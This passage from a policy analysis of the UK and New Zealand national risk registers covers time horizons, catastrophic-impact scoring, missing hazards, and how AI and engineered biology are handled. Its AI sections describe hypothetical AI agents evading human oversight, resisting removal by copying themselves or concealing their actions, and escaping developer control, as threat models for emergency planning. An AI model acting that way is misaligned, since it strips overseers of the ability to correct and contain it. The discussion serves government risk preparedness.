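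### How the horizon reached five years

The new five-year horizon first applied to the classified assessment that officials finished in autumn 2022, and it became public with the register of August 2023. The 2017 register had also used five years in its threshold for inclusion, so the change restored some of the foresight lost under the NSRA's two-year horizon.

The five-year horizon came out of what HM Government called the most substantial review of the NSRA since the assessment began. The Royal Academy of Engineering provided "external challenge" to the method, and the House of Lords inquiry also informed the review. The government listed the longer horizon among the results but did not say who had proposed it. The academy deserves some credit for the review as a whole, but the government's account gives no grounds for crediting it with the five-year figure. The Lords committee has a better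 claim because it publicly recommended five years in December 2021, several months before officials completed the new assessment. But the review was already under way by then, and officials may have been considering the idea.

The government's confidence in five-year estimates is a good reason to look beyond two years but a weaker reason to stop at five. If the annual chance of a solar storm is steady, an analyst who can estimate it over five years can calculate it over twenty just as confidently. Confidence falls mainly for dangers that are changing, so including only confident estimates leaves out the ones ministers most need. Officials already show the uncertainty on each entry, so they could have published the longer estimates with wide margins of error.

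HM Government uses one likelihood scale for accidents and attacks so that readers can compare them "like-for-like", but it assesses accidents over five years and attacks over two. If an accident and an attack each have a 0.3% chance of happening in any year, the accident has a 1.5% chance over five years and goes in band 3, while the attack has a 0.6% chance over two years and goes in band 2. The attack looks less likely only because officials counted fewer years. The effect is small for common threats, but the shorter horizon also applies to the deliberate release of a pathogen, one of the dangers that reformers most expect to grow.

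The five-year horizon has since spread beyond the register to the UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025), which compares threats to public health in more detail. The agency did not try a longer horizon for pandemics, though an official specialist assessment might have been a natural place to do so.

### Why a score of 5 is not a catastrophic-risk category

Officials call an impact score of 5 "catastrophic", but the label only describes the result of the same procedure that every entry goes through. Reformers wanted a separate category with its own method and its own owners.

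The bar is also low, since the 2023 and 2025 editions kept the 2020 figure of more than 1,000 deaths. Five entries had the top score in both:

- a pandemic
- failure of the national electricity network
- the largest attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- a civil nuclear accident
- a release of radiation from a nuclear site overseas

In 2026, loss of drinking water became the sixth risk at the highest impact level. In the previous edition, a year earlier, it had the lowest impact score, 1. The revision may well be right, and the government deserves credit for making it. But if officials could misjudge the failure of a familiar domestic system by four levels on a five-level scale, their scores for unprecedented events must be very uncertain.

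HM Government said that the register's scores focus mainly on harm within the UK, even when the event happens abroad. That is sensible for a national planning document, but a global catastrophic risk is defined by worldwide loss. A famine that killed 50 million people overseas could get a moderate score if Britain could still buy food, although damage to international relations would raise the score somewhat.

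The request for a separate list is graded *adapted* because the government's joint boards for catastrophic risks go some way towards separate ownership. The impact score would not have justified that grade, because its top row already existed in 2020, before most of these requests.

### Three catastrophic entries against the definition

The 2026 register gives a score of 5 to an unknown-pathogen pandemic, a national power outage and a loss of drinking water, but these risks differ greatly when measured against the two thresholds for a global catastrophe, which are 10 million deaths and the deaths of a tenth of humanity.

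| Entry | Official scenario | Compared with 10 million deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | Half the population falls ill; up to 840,000 UK deaths in the entry before 2026 | About ten times the threshold, if the same share died in every country |
| National power outage | Sudden loss of electricity, then rapid failure of water, sewage, fuel and communications | About one in seven people in the UK would have to die |
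| Loss of drinking water | Hundreds of thousands of customers affected in a severe case, possibly for weeks or months | Far below the threshold, even if many of those affected died |

The pandemic figure comes from the Cabinet Office's earlier online entry. It is based on the assumptions that half the population develops symptoms and that, of those people, 4% need hospital care and 2.5% die, according to a risk-assessment sheet published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). In a country of 67 million, that means about 1.34 million hospital patients and 840,000 deaths, or 1.25% of the population. The same death rate worldwide would kill about 100 million people.

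An ordinary entry in the register can therefore describe a global catastrophe by the lower threshold, so the claim that registers leave out such risks altogether is too strong. The scenario is also an unmitigated pandemic, which means officials no longer assume that the response will work. Hilton and Baylon had asked for two scenarios, and this is one of them.

But the scenario is still far short of the higher threshold, which is the death of a tenth of the population. If half the population caught the disease, it would have to kill 20% of them to reach that threshold, eight times the assumed rate. If half the population caught Neil Ferguson's worst-case bird flu, with a death rate of 60%, about 20 million people in the UK would die, and it would also score 5.

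In 2017 officials allowed for up to 750,000 deaths from pandemic influenza. The worst case since Covid-19 is 840,000 deaths, only 12% more. HM Government has replaced the influenza scenario with a generic pandemic scenario, and the Cabinet Office says its approach now covers all five routes of transmission. This corrects the earlier reliance on influenza but does not address the reformers' complaint about severity.

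The power and water entries describe national or regional emergencies. The UK government updated its assessment of a power failure with lessons from the voltage surge that blacked out much of Spain and Portugal in 2025. The Cabinet Office's *Water infrastructure failure or loss of drinking water*, an online entry from before the 2026 edition, starts with the failure of one or more treatment works in a single region. The government's guide mentions tankers, bottled water and, in the worst cases, moving people to places that still have a supply. Those measures depend on other regions being unaffected. During a national blackout, other countries could send generators, fuel and engineers. In a global catastrophe, there would be no unaffected region or country to help, which is a good reason to plan for it separately even if the first effects look like those of a blackout.

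The 2026 matrix nevertheless puts the pandemic and the water failure in the same square, with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 5 to 25%. A local planner may find that useful, since both events would need urgent preparation, but a minister deciding how much to spend on each would learn very little from it.

### A separate analysis for long-term risks

The 2020 register included some chronic risks, such as antimicrobial resistance and organised crime, alongside floods and terrorist attacks. The government removed the chronic risks in 2023 and developed a separate process for them. The 2025 register listed only their names because the analysis was still classified. The government released the analysis that July.

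The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, designed the method together. For each risk, their team reviewed the published evidence and had officials and academics challenge the findings. It then developed possible futures, using existing government scenarios where possible and workshops otherwise, and mapped which chronic and acute risks were most likely to affect one another. The team identified 26 risks under seven themes, including climate change, fraud, skills shortages and the growth of engineering biology. The public document has chapters on 25 of them because the analysis of end-to-end encryption is under review.

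The 26 risks have no likelihood bands or impact scores. The UK Government argues that "traditional, probabilistic impact assessments" work less well for problems that are widespread and continuous. This is right for many of the risks. The British population is already ageing, so it would make little sense to estimate the chance that ageing will occur by 2040. It is more useful to describe how ageing might affect hospitals, taxes and the supply of carers.

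There is also no fixed assessment period. The figure of twenty years appears in advice to organisations that want to run their own workshops. Participants choose several chronic risks, perhaps at random, and write a short scenario in which the risks combine. They then work out the consequences two to three, three to five, and five to twenty years ahead, before choosing what to change. In the example given, criminals use artificial intelligence to write better ransomware while firms struggle to hire people who can defend against it.

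This exercise works well for a company or a council but is an awkward way to study extreme risks. The advice is to consider improbable ideas, but to avoid "overly utopian or dystopian perspectives" and to ask about the upside if the discussion becomes too bleak. The last two instructions would usually make a workshop more balanced, but a group trying to imagine the collapse of the world's food supply would have to ignore them.

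The 2026 rules require the department that owns an acute risk to show, at every update of the NSRA and the register, how chronic risks appear in it, interact with it and make it worse. The owner of the pandemic entry, for example, would need to consider antimicrobial resistance, because more patients would die of secondary infections if antibiotics no longer worked. This is an improvement on a separate long-term report that departments can ignore. But the evidence goes into a scenario that officials still judge over five years at most. If a trend will make an engineered pandemic much more likely in 2040 but only slightly more likely by 2031, the owner can record the trend accurately without changing the score.

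Neither document therefore fully covers a dangerous event that may become likely in ten or fifteen years. Such an event is too distant to affect the register's likelihood score, and because it would be sudden, the chronic analysis covers only the trends that might lead to it. The government has not met the House of Lords committee's request for a 15-year assessment. It has provided something close to the part on chronic risks but no equivalent for the rest. Its response now merits *adapted*, up from *acknowledged* for its answers of 2022 and 2023.

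The Chronic Risks Analysis describes trends rather than scenarios that departments have to plan for, but ministers sometimes treat it as if it provided them. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include an extreme scenario for artificial intelligence. The minister, Dan Jarvis (2026), replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the analysis already incorporated the challenges from AI.

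James Ginns feared in 2023 that a register of chronic risks would become subordinate to the main one, and there are signs of this. Officials can revise entries in the main register at any time, whereas the UK Government calls the chronic analysis a "snapshot in time" and plans a new version before the end of the Parliament. The measures the analysis describes are examples that may not represent current policy. The requirement on risk owners helps to counter this, but how much it helps will depend on whether the Cabinet Office rejects assessments that mention chronic risks only in passing.

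### Hazards still missing from the public list

Several hazards that reformers discuss have no entry of their own in the 2023 or 2025 registers. None of the additions officials have described for 2026 fills these gaps.

| Hazard | Nearest public entry | What the entry leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear winter | Nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK or its allies | A war large enough to damage harvests worldwide |
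| Very large volcanic eruption | Volcanic eruption, with an impact of 3 in 2025 | An eruption that cools the climate and causes food shortages |
| Asteroid impact | None | The whole hazard |
| Global crop failure | Food supply contamination | A shortage with causes other than contamination |

Nuclear winter is the cooling that could follow if smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight for years. The register's nearest entry has an impact score of 4, lower than the score for the loss of drinking water, so it presumably describes a limited nuclear exchange or one whose effects stay far from the UK. If British harvests failed and imports stopped, the score could not plausibly be as low as 4. In 2023 the entry's title excluded only a miscalculation involving the UK, but by 2025 it also excluded one involving the UK's allies, so the entry would not cover a nuclear war between Russia and NATO.

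The UK government argues that plans for common consequences also help in unlisted emergencies. It also attributes some gaps to secrecy, noting in its guide to the 2026 edition that some highly sensitive areas involving conflict "are not published or individually listed". Both explanations are reasonable in general, but they fit some of the four hazards better than others.

Secrecy may well explain the gap on nuclear war. A published scenario for an attack on Britain could reveal weaknesses or military plans, and the Cabinet Office is updating the classified crisis plans known as the "War Books" for the first time since 2004. Officials may have assessed nuclear winter as part of that work, but outsiders can't tell, so they can't fairly say the government has ignored it. But most of what a government would need to know about nuclear winter concerns crops, trade and food stocks, and it could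 publish that part without describing how the war began.

Secrecy is a poor explanation for why some natural hazards are missing from the public list. Asteroid strikes involve no hostile intentions that would need to be kept secret, and volcanologists discuss large eruptions openly. The government says it withholds entries only for specific reasons such as security and commercial confidentiality, so the NSRA very probably has no separate entry for these hazards either.

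The low likelihood of an asteroid impact is enough reason to leave it off the register, as the Cabinet Office argued in 2021. The Cambridge researchers' own estimate of one in a million per century is about 1 in 20 million over five years, a thousand times below the threshold in the 2017 register. A register with a likelihood threshold like this will always exclude such an event, so reformers who want it covered need a separate method without one.

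A very large eruption is much harder to leave out on grounds of low likelihood. Tambora, in what is now Indonesia, erupted in 1815, and harvests failed across much of Europe the following year. Even if an eruption of that size happens only once in a thousand years, its chance over five years is about 0.5%, a hundred times the 2017 threshold and enough for band 2. In 2025 officials revised the volcanic entry's "variations", the alternative versions that planners may consider alongside the main scenario. The impact score stayed at 3, which on the register's example scale means no more than 200 deaths.

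Crop failure shows the limits of planning for common consequences. To prepare for a food shortage whatever its cause, officials need to decide how large a shortage to plan for and how long it might last. The classified assessment may cover this, but the public register still has no entry from which a supermarket or local council could learn how severe a shortage the government has in mind.

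## How the UK register treats artificial intelligence and engineered biology

In the UK register, officials treat artificial intelligence mainly as something that makes other emergencies worse, and they have published no separate scenario for an engineered pandemic. Ministers often talk about AI and engineered biology, and departments spend heavily on both, but a danger gets a planning scenario and a responsible department only when it has its own entry in the register.

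Ord and colleagues gave AI and biosecurity a chapter each in *Future Proof* because they thought policymakers paid less attention to these subjects than to climate change and nuclear security. *Future Proof* rated the government's focus on AI as amber, meaning limited, and its focus on biosecurity as between amber and red, where red means almost complete neglect.

### Ten requests in the two fields

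Ord and colleagues worried about deliberate misuse of AI, such as faked videos, and about AI accidents in vehicles or energy systems. They also expected slower damage from mass unemployment or from a few companies gaining too much power. They considered a human-level AI whose aims conflicted with human values an extreme risk. In biology, they focused on laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks, which they found more concerning this century than natural pandemics.

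Apart from the computing power, the requests with a price would have cost £4.3 million a year, plus £3 million once.

| Request | Cost | What the government did | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track progress in AI | £600,000 a year | Founded the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute | Adopted |
| Bring AI experts into departments and Parliament | £1.5 million a year | Gathered more than 100 specialists in the institute | Adapted |
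| Provide free computing power for AI safety and other socially useful work | £35 million a year | Built a larger pool, open to many kinds of research | Adapted |
| Keep AI out of nuclear command, control and communications | No figure | Promised human political control of nuclear weapons | Adapted |
| Stress-test computer and AI systems throughout their lives | £200,000 a year | Tested companies' models and searched government code for flaws | Adapted |
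| Bring the definition of lethal autonomous weapons into line with other countries' | No figure | Would not adopt an official definition | Declined |
| Make one body responsible for all biological threats | £1 million a year | Named a lead minister and left the work with several departments | Adapted |
| Offer a prize for clinical metagenomics | £3 million once | Funded hospital and public health programmes directly | Adapted |
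| Set up a Biosecurity Leadership Council, with a liaison officer | £1 million a year | Announced a council of that name in 2023 | Adopted |
| Screen all DNA synthesis orders and regulate synthesis machines | No figure | Issued voluntary guidance in 2024 | Adapted |

The grade for the Leadership Council does not cover the liaison officer, who would have connected bioscientists with the police and intelligence agencies. The grade for DNA synthesis covers the 2024 guidance.

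These requests did better than the governance proposals in the same plan, none of which the government adopted outright. Most of the requests were for staff, money or guidance, which ministers can provide without giving up authority.

The AI Safety Institute opened in November 2023 and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It gives the government its own measurements of AI progress, as Ord and colleagues wanted, and is far larger than £600,000 a year could have funded. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 explains the institute's creation better than the 2021 think-tank report does, although Jade Leung, who contributed to the report's AI chapter, became the institute's chief technology officer.

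The AI minister confirmed to Parliament that the institute was testing the newest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). The minister also described weeks of work with AI companies and the US government to keep the institute's pre-release access to the most powerful models. If that access depends on the developers' consent, the institute could lose it just when a model is most dangerous.

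The government has also provided more computing power than the reformers asked for. In 2023 it promised £300 million for the AI Research Resource, which gives researchers free use of supercomputers in Bristol and Cambridge. That would have paid for the reformers' proposed pool for more than eight years. But safety researchers have to share the machines with researchers in fields such as medicine and climate.

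In 2022 the Ministry of Defence promised that humans would keep political control of nuclear weapons, however it used AI in strategic systems. This is weaker than what Ord and colleagues requested. They wanted no AI anywhere in the nuclear command system, because the history of nuclear near misses suggests that automation makes an accidental launch more likely. Even if the prime minister makes the final decision, it could be a terrible one if an AI system has misread the radar. They also wanted the UK to renounce cyber operations against other countries' nuclear command systems, since a government that finds an intruder in its network may fear that an attack has begun.

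The reformers wanted experts to stress-test systems during development, training and deployment, at regular intervals, and before the systems were retired. The government has done some of this. According to Narayan, two pilot programmes used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories across 18 departments. That is about two and a half per repository, which suggests that regular testing would find many more. The government has extended the programme.

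### Progress on biosecurity

Ord and colleagues wanted one body to be responsible for natural outbreaks, accidents and attacks. They preferred a National Centre for Biosecurity, which would also have developed tests that could detect any pathogen, but they would have accepted a UK Health Security Agency with a broad enough remit. A parliamentary committee had asked for such a centre in December 2020, but the government did not agree.

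Ministers instead published a Biological Security Strategy in June 2023 that kept the work in several departments under a lead minister. Defence Online (2026) reported that departments expected to meet all the strategy's medium-term commitments by 2028. One is a Network of National Biosecurity Centres, whose £1.83 billion of funding is about 1,800 times the annual cost of the single body. The network should be much more useful in an outbreak than a small coordinating office, but it leaves unclear who is accountable if, for example, a threat falls between the departments for health, farming and defence.

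The prize was for clinical metagenomics, in which a laboratory sequences all the genetic material in a patient's sample and compares it with known pathogens. Ord and colleagues estimated that this would cost about £100 a sample and argued that it would have identified Covid-19 immediately as a new relative of SARS. They favoured a prize because it attracts many teams and pays only for success. The government has instead funded metagenomics through the NHS and the UK Health Security Agency, though the funding method matters little if hospitals get a working test.

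The voluntary approach to DNA synthesis is a more serious compromise. Companies make DNA to order, and without checks a customer could buy the parts of a dangerous virus. The 2024 guidance encourages suppliers to check orders against known threats and verify who their customers are. Ord and colleagues were willing to accept self-regulation at first, but only if it achieved full coverage. Partial coverage is much less useful here than against ordinary accidents, because an attacker can choose the supplier. If companies that fill 90% of orders screen them, the attacker can go to one of the others or buy a desktop DNA synthesiser.

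### AI in three editions of the register

In the 2023 register, the UK Government mentioned AI in the foreword as a source of opportunities and risks, and described it briefly among the chronic risks. In the 2025 edition, it named AI in a list of 26 chronic risks. The analysis published that July has a chapter on the "impacts from use and capability" of AI, which the government groups with cyber threats, dependence on digital platforms and the dominance of large technology companies.

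In its guide to the 2026 edition, the UK government still calls AI a chronic risk but pays more attention to how AI affects acute risks. It says AI can automate cyber attacks, make them faster and lower the skill they require. Departments that own acute risks must now show how AI affects those risks. The new entries include cyber attacks on water and data infrastructure, and a "digital resilience failure" modelled partly on the global IT outage of July 2024.

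Neither the 2023 nor the 2025 edition had an entry for loss of control of an AI system or for AI-assisted weapons development. Neither is among the seven risks that officials say they added in 2026, so the current edition very probably omits both too. The classified assessment might include them, but when an MP asked about an extreme AI scenario in February 2026, the minister pointed to the chronic risks analysis.

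The 2026 matrix gives the general entry for cyber attacks a moderate impact score and a likelihood of 5 to 25% over two years. *AI minister Kanishka Narayan says major UK cyberattack is inevitable* (Ingham, 2026) reported a much more alarming view in October. The minister's prediction is compatible with the register's estimate because it covers a longer period. If the chance of a major attack were 15% in every two-year period, the chance of at least one over twenty years would be about 80%.

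The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes AI loss of control as a risk in which "autonomous AI systems evade human oversight". This risk does not fit well into either of the register's main types of acute risk. Analysts assess a malicious act by estimating what an attacker wants and can do. An AI agent that exceeds its instructions may have no human attacker behind it, and intelligence agencies have little experience of judging an AI system's aims.

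Treating the incident as an ordinary technical failure would also be misleading. Unlike the faulty software update behind the 2024 outage, an AI agent might resist removal by copying itself to other computers or concealing what it had done. Officials would have to decide whether to estimate the likelihood over two years, as for an attack, or five, as for an accident.

AI-assisted weapons development fits more easily into the register. Analysts already assess attackers' capability when they score chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, so they can account for a chatbot that helps someone with little training make a nerve agent. But a large increase in likelihood may not change the score. If AI raised the chance of such an attack within two years ninefold, from 0.02% to 0.18%, it would still be in the lowest likelihood band.

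### No separate scenario for an engineered pandemic

The register covers biology in more detail, with one entry for a pandemic, one for the accidental release of a pathogen from a laboratory, and three for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks of different sizes. The largest attack has the top impact score and is in a lower likelihood band than a national power failure. The public titles combine all four kinds of weapon, so readers can't tell how much of the score comes from biological weapons.

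The UK register's pandemic entry is broad enough to cover an engineered disease, whether it began with an attack or a laboratory accident. The government describes the entry as a pandemic caused by an "as-yet unknown pathogen" and doesn't say where the pathogen comes from. However, the public register has no separate estimate of how likely or severe an engineered pandemic would be.

A single plan for natural and engineered pandemics mostly makes sense for hospitals, which need staff, beds and protective equipment whether a virus came from a bat or a laboratory. Separate plans would waste effort. But someone designing a pathogen could choose one that existing vaccines do not stop, or release it in several cities at once. The assumption that half the population falls ill covers neither condition, so officials should at least test the general plan against both.

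The combined entry is much less useful for prevention, because it can hide a large increase in the risk of an engineered pandemic. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a natural pandemic over five years and an independent 2% chance of an engineered one. The chance of at least one is then 11.8%, which is in the same likelihood band as the natural risk alone. The chance of an engineered pandemic could rise to almost 17% before the total passed 25% and moved up a band. If officials assessed the 2% risk separately over the same five years, it would be in band 3 with the highest impact score, and ministers would see it on the matrix.

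A separate entry would also make it clearer who should prevent an engineered pandemic. The health department can lead the response to any pandemic, but it doesn't control DNA suppliers or investigate terrorists. The chronic risks analysis has a chapter on the expansion of engineering biology, which is a good place to follow the technology over time. But the chapter doesn't give planners an emergency to prepare for, and an engineered pandemic would be one from the day doctors noticed it.

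### The argument over a separate AI entry

A register entry for AI would give the risk a lead department, as every entry has one. The work is currently spread across several bodies. The AI Security Institute tests models and is working with the National Cyber Security Centre and the culture department on plans for AI incidents. A taskforce under Lord Vallance, the former chief scientific adviser, leads the wider effort.

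The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has also announced an AI Cabinet committee, which he will chair, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). A committee led by the prime minister has more authority than any single department. But the committee must also promote the benefits of AI, and a future prime minister may have less interest in it. A lead department would remain responsible for the plan when attention moved elsewhere.

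The entry would also need a scenario, which may be the most useful part for people outside central government. A hospital manager who reads only that AI makes cyber attacks worse cannot tell whether to plan for an afternoon without one AI service or three weeks without any networked computers. The register exists largely to provide that kind of information.

Officials can also use a scenario to rehearse their response. In 2027, the government plans to hold Operation ALBISTON SHADOW, which Defence Online calls the largest UK home defence exercise in decades. Ministers and hundreds of officials will practise responding to hybrid attacks, which combine methods such as sabotage and cyber attacks. Some of those skills would help in an AI emergency, but rehearsing against a hostile state does not prepare ministers for an incident that no one is behind and that the company that built the system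 can't stop.

One objection to an AI entry is that nobody agrees what scenario it should describe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) covers six dangers that researchers commonly discuss: weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks, environmental harm, geopolitical conflict, sudden loss of control, and gradual loss of control. A single entry for all six would be useless to planners, because responding to a cyber attack has little in common with responding to environmental damage.

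The same paper suggests a way around this. It traces each danger step by step from the initial hazard to the eventual harm, which is much of the work of writing a scenario. It also distinguishes sudden from gradual loss of control, which matches the government's own division between acute and chronic risks. Gradual loss of control, in which people slowly hand over so many decisions to AI that they can no longer take them back, belongs in the chronic analysis because no emergency service can respond to it. An AI agent that escapes its developer's control and disrupts payments by the next day would be an acute emergency.

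The register does not require certainty about the cause of an emergency. Officials already plan for Disease X without knowing what it will be. They could likewise assume that an AI agent spreads through several companies' systems and that engineers need ten days to remove it. But past pandemics give officials some idea of what is plausible. There is no similar record of large AI emergencies, so early scenarios would be little more than educated guesses.

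The likelihood is harder to settle. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) considered 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years, the period the register uses for accidents. They gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm if current trends continue. On the register, each of those 18 would be in band 4, alongside a pandemic.

The examples of catastrophic harm were more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. The UK alone lost more than £300 billion during the first year of Covid-19, so a high probability of such a loss somewhere in the world does not imply a high probability of mass death in Britain. The 18 risks must also overlap a great deal. If they were independent and each had a 10% chance of occurring within five years, the probability of at least one catastrophe in that period would be about 85%, and few governments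 act as if it were that high.

The survey still makes it hard to argue that the danger from AI is too unlikely to include in the register. Even if the experts overestimated it tenfold, the chance would be 1%, which is 200 times the threshold for inclusion in the 2017 register. Officials could give the entry a wide margin of error.

The best objection to a separate entry for AI is that AI affects so many other risks that the register would count the same harm twice. If criminals use AI to attack a water company, the attack belongs with cyber attacks on water infrastructure. The company needs the same backups whether or not the attackers used AI, and the department that already works with the company should own the plan. This is a strong argument against an entry called "artificial intelligence", and the government is right to ask every risk owner to consider AI.

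Sudden loss of control over AI does not fit naturally under any existing entry in the UK register. Officials could add one entry for it and keep AI-assisted attacks under their current entries. They could then treat an AI-assisted biological weapon as a more severe version of the biological attack already listed, with its own estimate of likelihood.

An entry on the register would not guarantee good preparation, as the gaps in the influenza plan showed. The government can also start planning without one, as it has for incidents with AI agents. But that planning began with a ministerial decision in response to fast-moving events, and an entry would oblige officials to keep the plans up to date after ministers' attention had moved elsewhere.

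### Planning for an AI emergency

Reformers used to ask the government to monitor AI, but now ask how it would cope with a serious incident. In June 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience called for a national system for reporting AI incidents, starting with the government's own use of AI in public services. It also wanted officials to have the staff to investigate and respond to incidents. Reports of small failures would then warn officials of larger ones, as they do in aviation.

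Researchers at RAND Europe, a policy institute, published proposals in 2025 for emergencies in which people lose control of an AI system. The proposals cover how to detect an incident, when to alert senior decision makers and how to contain the damage. Detection may be the hardest of these for a government, because the first evidence would probably be inside a private company. A good plan would therefore need an agreed way for the company's engineers to reach the officials on duty, and those officials would need some authority to act on the warning.

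In October 2026 Narayan told Parliament that officials were developing plans for cases in which AI agents cause serious harm. Ministers were also considering whether the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before the House of Lords, could help organisations identify and report near misses. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's proposal on incident reporting counts as *acknowledged*, because the government had taken up the idea but had not put a system in place by early December.

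The bill will already require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. This requirement might not cover an AI agent that escaped its restrictions but did no damage before someone stopped it, although officials could learn most from this kind of event. Twenty-four hours may also be too long in a serious case. The Cabinet Office has warned that a major incident with AI agents "could play out quicker and wider" than the emergencies governments are built to handle.

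Money is no longer the main obstacle. The Prime Minister's Office says the latest Budget added £500 million for AI-powered cyber defences, testing of advanced AI, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last spending review. The AI funding requested in *Future Proof* came to £37.3 million a year, most of it for computing power.

Official warnings have become much stronger since the register came out in July. On 30 November the AI Security Institute published its directors' *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). They wrote that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they were "highly uncertain" about this. The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) that they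 also found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

Burnham told a parliamentary committee the same day that there had been more AI-assisted cyber attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. This fits the register, which treats AI as something that makes existing threats worse. An attack in November had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline, and Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted it.

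The letter raises a different risk, that people will no longer be able to oversee the systems they build. It does not give officials a likelihood score, and the uncertainty expressed in it is a reason to treat any score with caution. But a letter from the government's own specialists is enough to establish loss of control as a plausible emergency.

The letter also weakens the case for leaving the subject to the chronic risks analysis, because it reported that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". The government can revise the register sooner than that analysis, so it could add an entry for sudden loss of control now and change the scenario as the evidence improves.

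## Boyd and Wilson's proposals for New Zealand

Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson began writing about New Zealand's exposure to existential risks when the public could not read the national risk register. Boyd, who has a doctorate in philosophy, runs the research company Adapt Research and the charity Islands for the Future of Humanity. Wilson is a research professor of public health at the University of Otago, Wellington. Many of their proposals resemble the British ones, but they emphasize geography much more. They expect a distant catastrophe to affect New Zealand mainly through a loss of imports, and a register built around domestic emergencies can easily leave that out.

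### What New Zealand publishes about its risks

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) runs the register. DPMC says it names a "strategic coordination agency" for each national risk to lead the government's long-term work, while lead agencies prepare for the emergency and manage the response. Boards of senior officials oversee the system.

New Zealand's national risk register was secret in 2021. In *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks*, Boyd and Wilson (2021) could report only that it apparently held 42 risks and allegedly included "maximum credible" threats. Outsiders sometimes obtained fragments through official information requests. DPMC (2023) released an old draft of a national risk report in response to one such request, but warned that it was considerably out of date.

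Officials now publish the list of risks, though the total keeps changing. New Zealand's Cabinet Office gave it as 42 in May 2024. *Building New Zealand's Long-term Resilience to Hazards* (DPMC and Ministry for the Environment, 2025) listed 22 hazards in its August 2025 draft but 14 in the final version that November. Another 11 security threats brought the total to 25 national risks. By November 2026 DPMC gave the total as 28, but its table still had 25 rows. The two figures would match if officials now count failures of water, telecommunications, transport and energy as four risks instead of one. Regrouping probably explains most of the other changes too.

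Each entry has a short description and the names of the responsible agencies, but no likelihood, impact score or scenario. A hospital manager can learn that the Ministry of Health coordinates work on communicable disease, but not how severe an outbreak the ministry is planning for. Boyd and Wilson (2026), in *Substantial progress on national resilience briefing*, called the entries "a list of bad things".

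### How hidden assumptions change a ranking

Boyd and Wilson argued in a 2023 paper in *Risk Analysis* that the ranking of risks in any country's register depends on assumptions that governments rarely explain or justify. They invented six risks, ranked them by expected deaths, and then varied the scenario (challenging or worst case), the time horizon (one year or fifty), the discount rate on future losses (0% or 3% a year) and the decision rule. The ranking changed in seven of eight analyses. Because the risks were invented, this shows that assumptions can change a ranking, but not how often they would change a real one.

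A smaller example, also with invented numbers, shows how this happens. Suppose a flood has a 10% chance each year of killing 100 people, and an earthquake has a 1% chance of killing 500. An engineered disease is impossible for the next 25 years, then has a 1% chance each year of killing 2,500. In the worst case, the flood kills 2,000 people and the earthquake 10,000, each with a 0.1% chance each year.

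| Scenario | Horizon | Discount rate | Flood | Earthquake | Engineered disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenging | 1 year | None | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Challenging | 50 years | None | 500 | 250 | 625 |
| Challenging | 50 years | 3% | 257 | 129 | 208 |
| Worst case | 1 year | None | 2 | 10 | 0 |

The figures are expected deaths, and the three risks rank in a different order in every row. The longer horizon moves the disease to the top, and discounting moves it back below the flood. These changes occur only because the danger from the disease grows over time. A government that wants readers to understand its ranking therefore has to publish how it expects each risk to change, as well as the period it considered.

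Boyd and Wilson would replace the usual risk matrix with a list ranked by expected harm. Two of their hypothetical risks fell in the same high-priority corner of a matrix, although one had twenty times the expected deaths of the other. A ranked list, however, is only as stable as its estimates. Boyd and Wilson mention that Swiss officials put the annual chance of a severe solar storm at 1 in 80 in 2015 and 1 in 1,700 in 2020. They reasonably conclude that uncertainty is no excuse for leaving out extreme risks, since registers already include very uncertain ones. But a twenty-one-fold revision would move a risk far down the list, so officials would need to publish the list with wide uncertainty ranges.

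The New Zealand government has published enough figures for a short list of this kind. DPMC and the Ministry for the Environment give the frequency and possible death toll of two kinds of pandemic (assuming no countermeasures) and of a large tsunami. The last column shows frequency multiplied by death toll.

| Event | Frequency | Deaths | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less devastating pandemic | Once in 25 years | 15,000 to 27,000 | 600 to 1,080 |
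| Highly infectious, highly virulent pandemic | Once in 200 years | 375,000 to 450,000 | 1,875 to 2,250 |
| Tsunami | Once in 500 years | 33,000 | 66 |

The worse pandemic is one-eighth as likely as the milder one but accounts for at least twice as many expected deaths, and about thirty times as many as the tsunami. It would kill 7 to 8.5% of New Zealand's roughly 5.3 million people, whereas the British planning scenario assumes 1.25%. The August draft already included these figures, although officials did not use them to rank anything. Boyd and Wilson's complaint that officials overlook global catastrophes is therefore too broad in the case of natural pandemics.

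### Whose losses count

Anyone ranking risks by expected deaths also has to decide whose deaths to count. In *Existential Risks*, Boyd and Wilson (2018) estimated how many years of life New Zealanders would lose over the next thousand years if an existential catastrophe happened. They assumed a stable population of six million from 2040.

| Discount rate | People alive now | People not yet born | Total life-years |
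|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70 million | 515 million | 585 million |
| 3% | 53 million | 133 million | 186 million |

They then valued a year of life at NZ$45,000, about the country's economic output per person, and assumed a 0.1% chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming year. With the largest total, they found that New Zealand could rationally spend up to NZ$26 billion to eliminate that chance. A different moral choice, to count only people alive now and discount at 3%, would give about NZ$2.4 billion in the same calculation.

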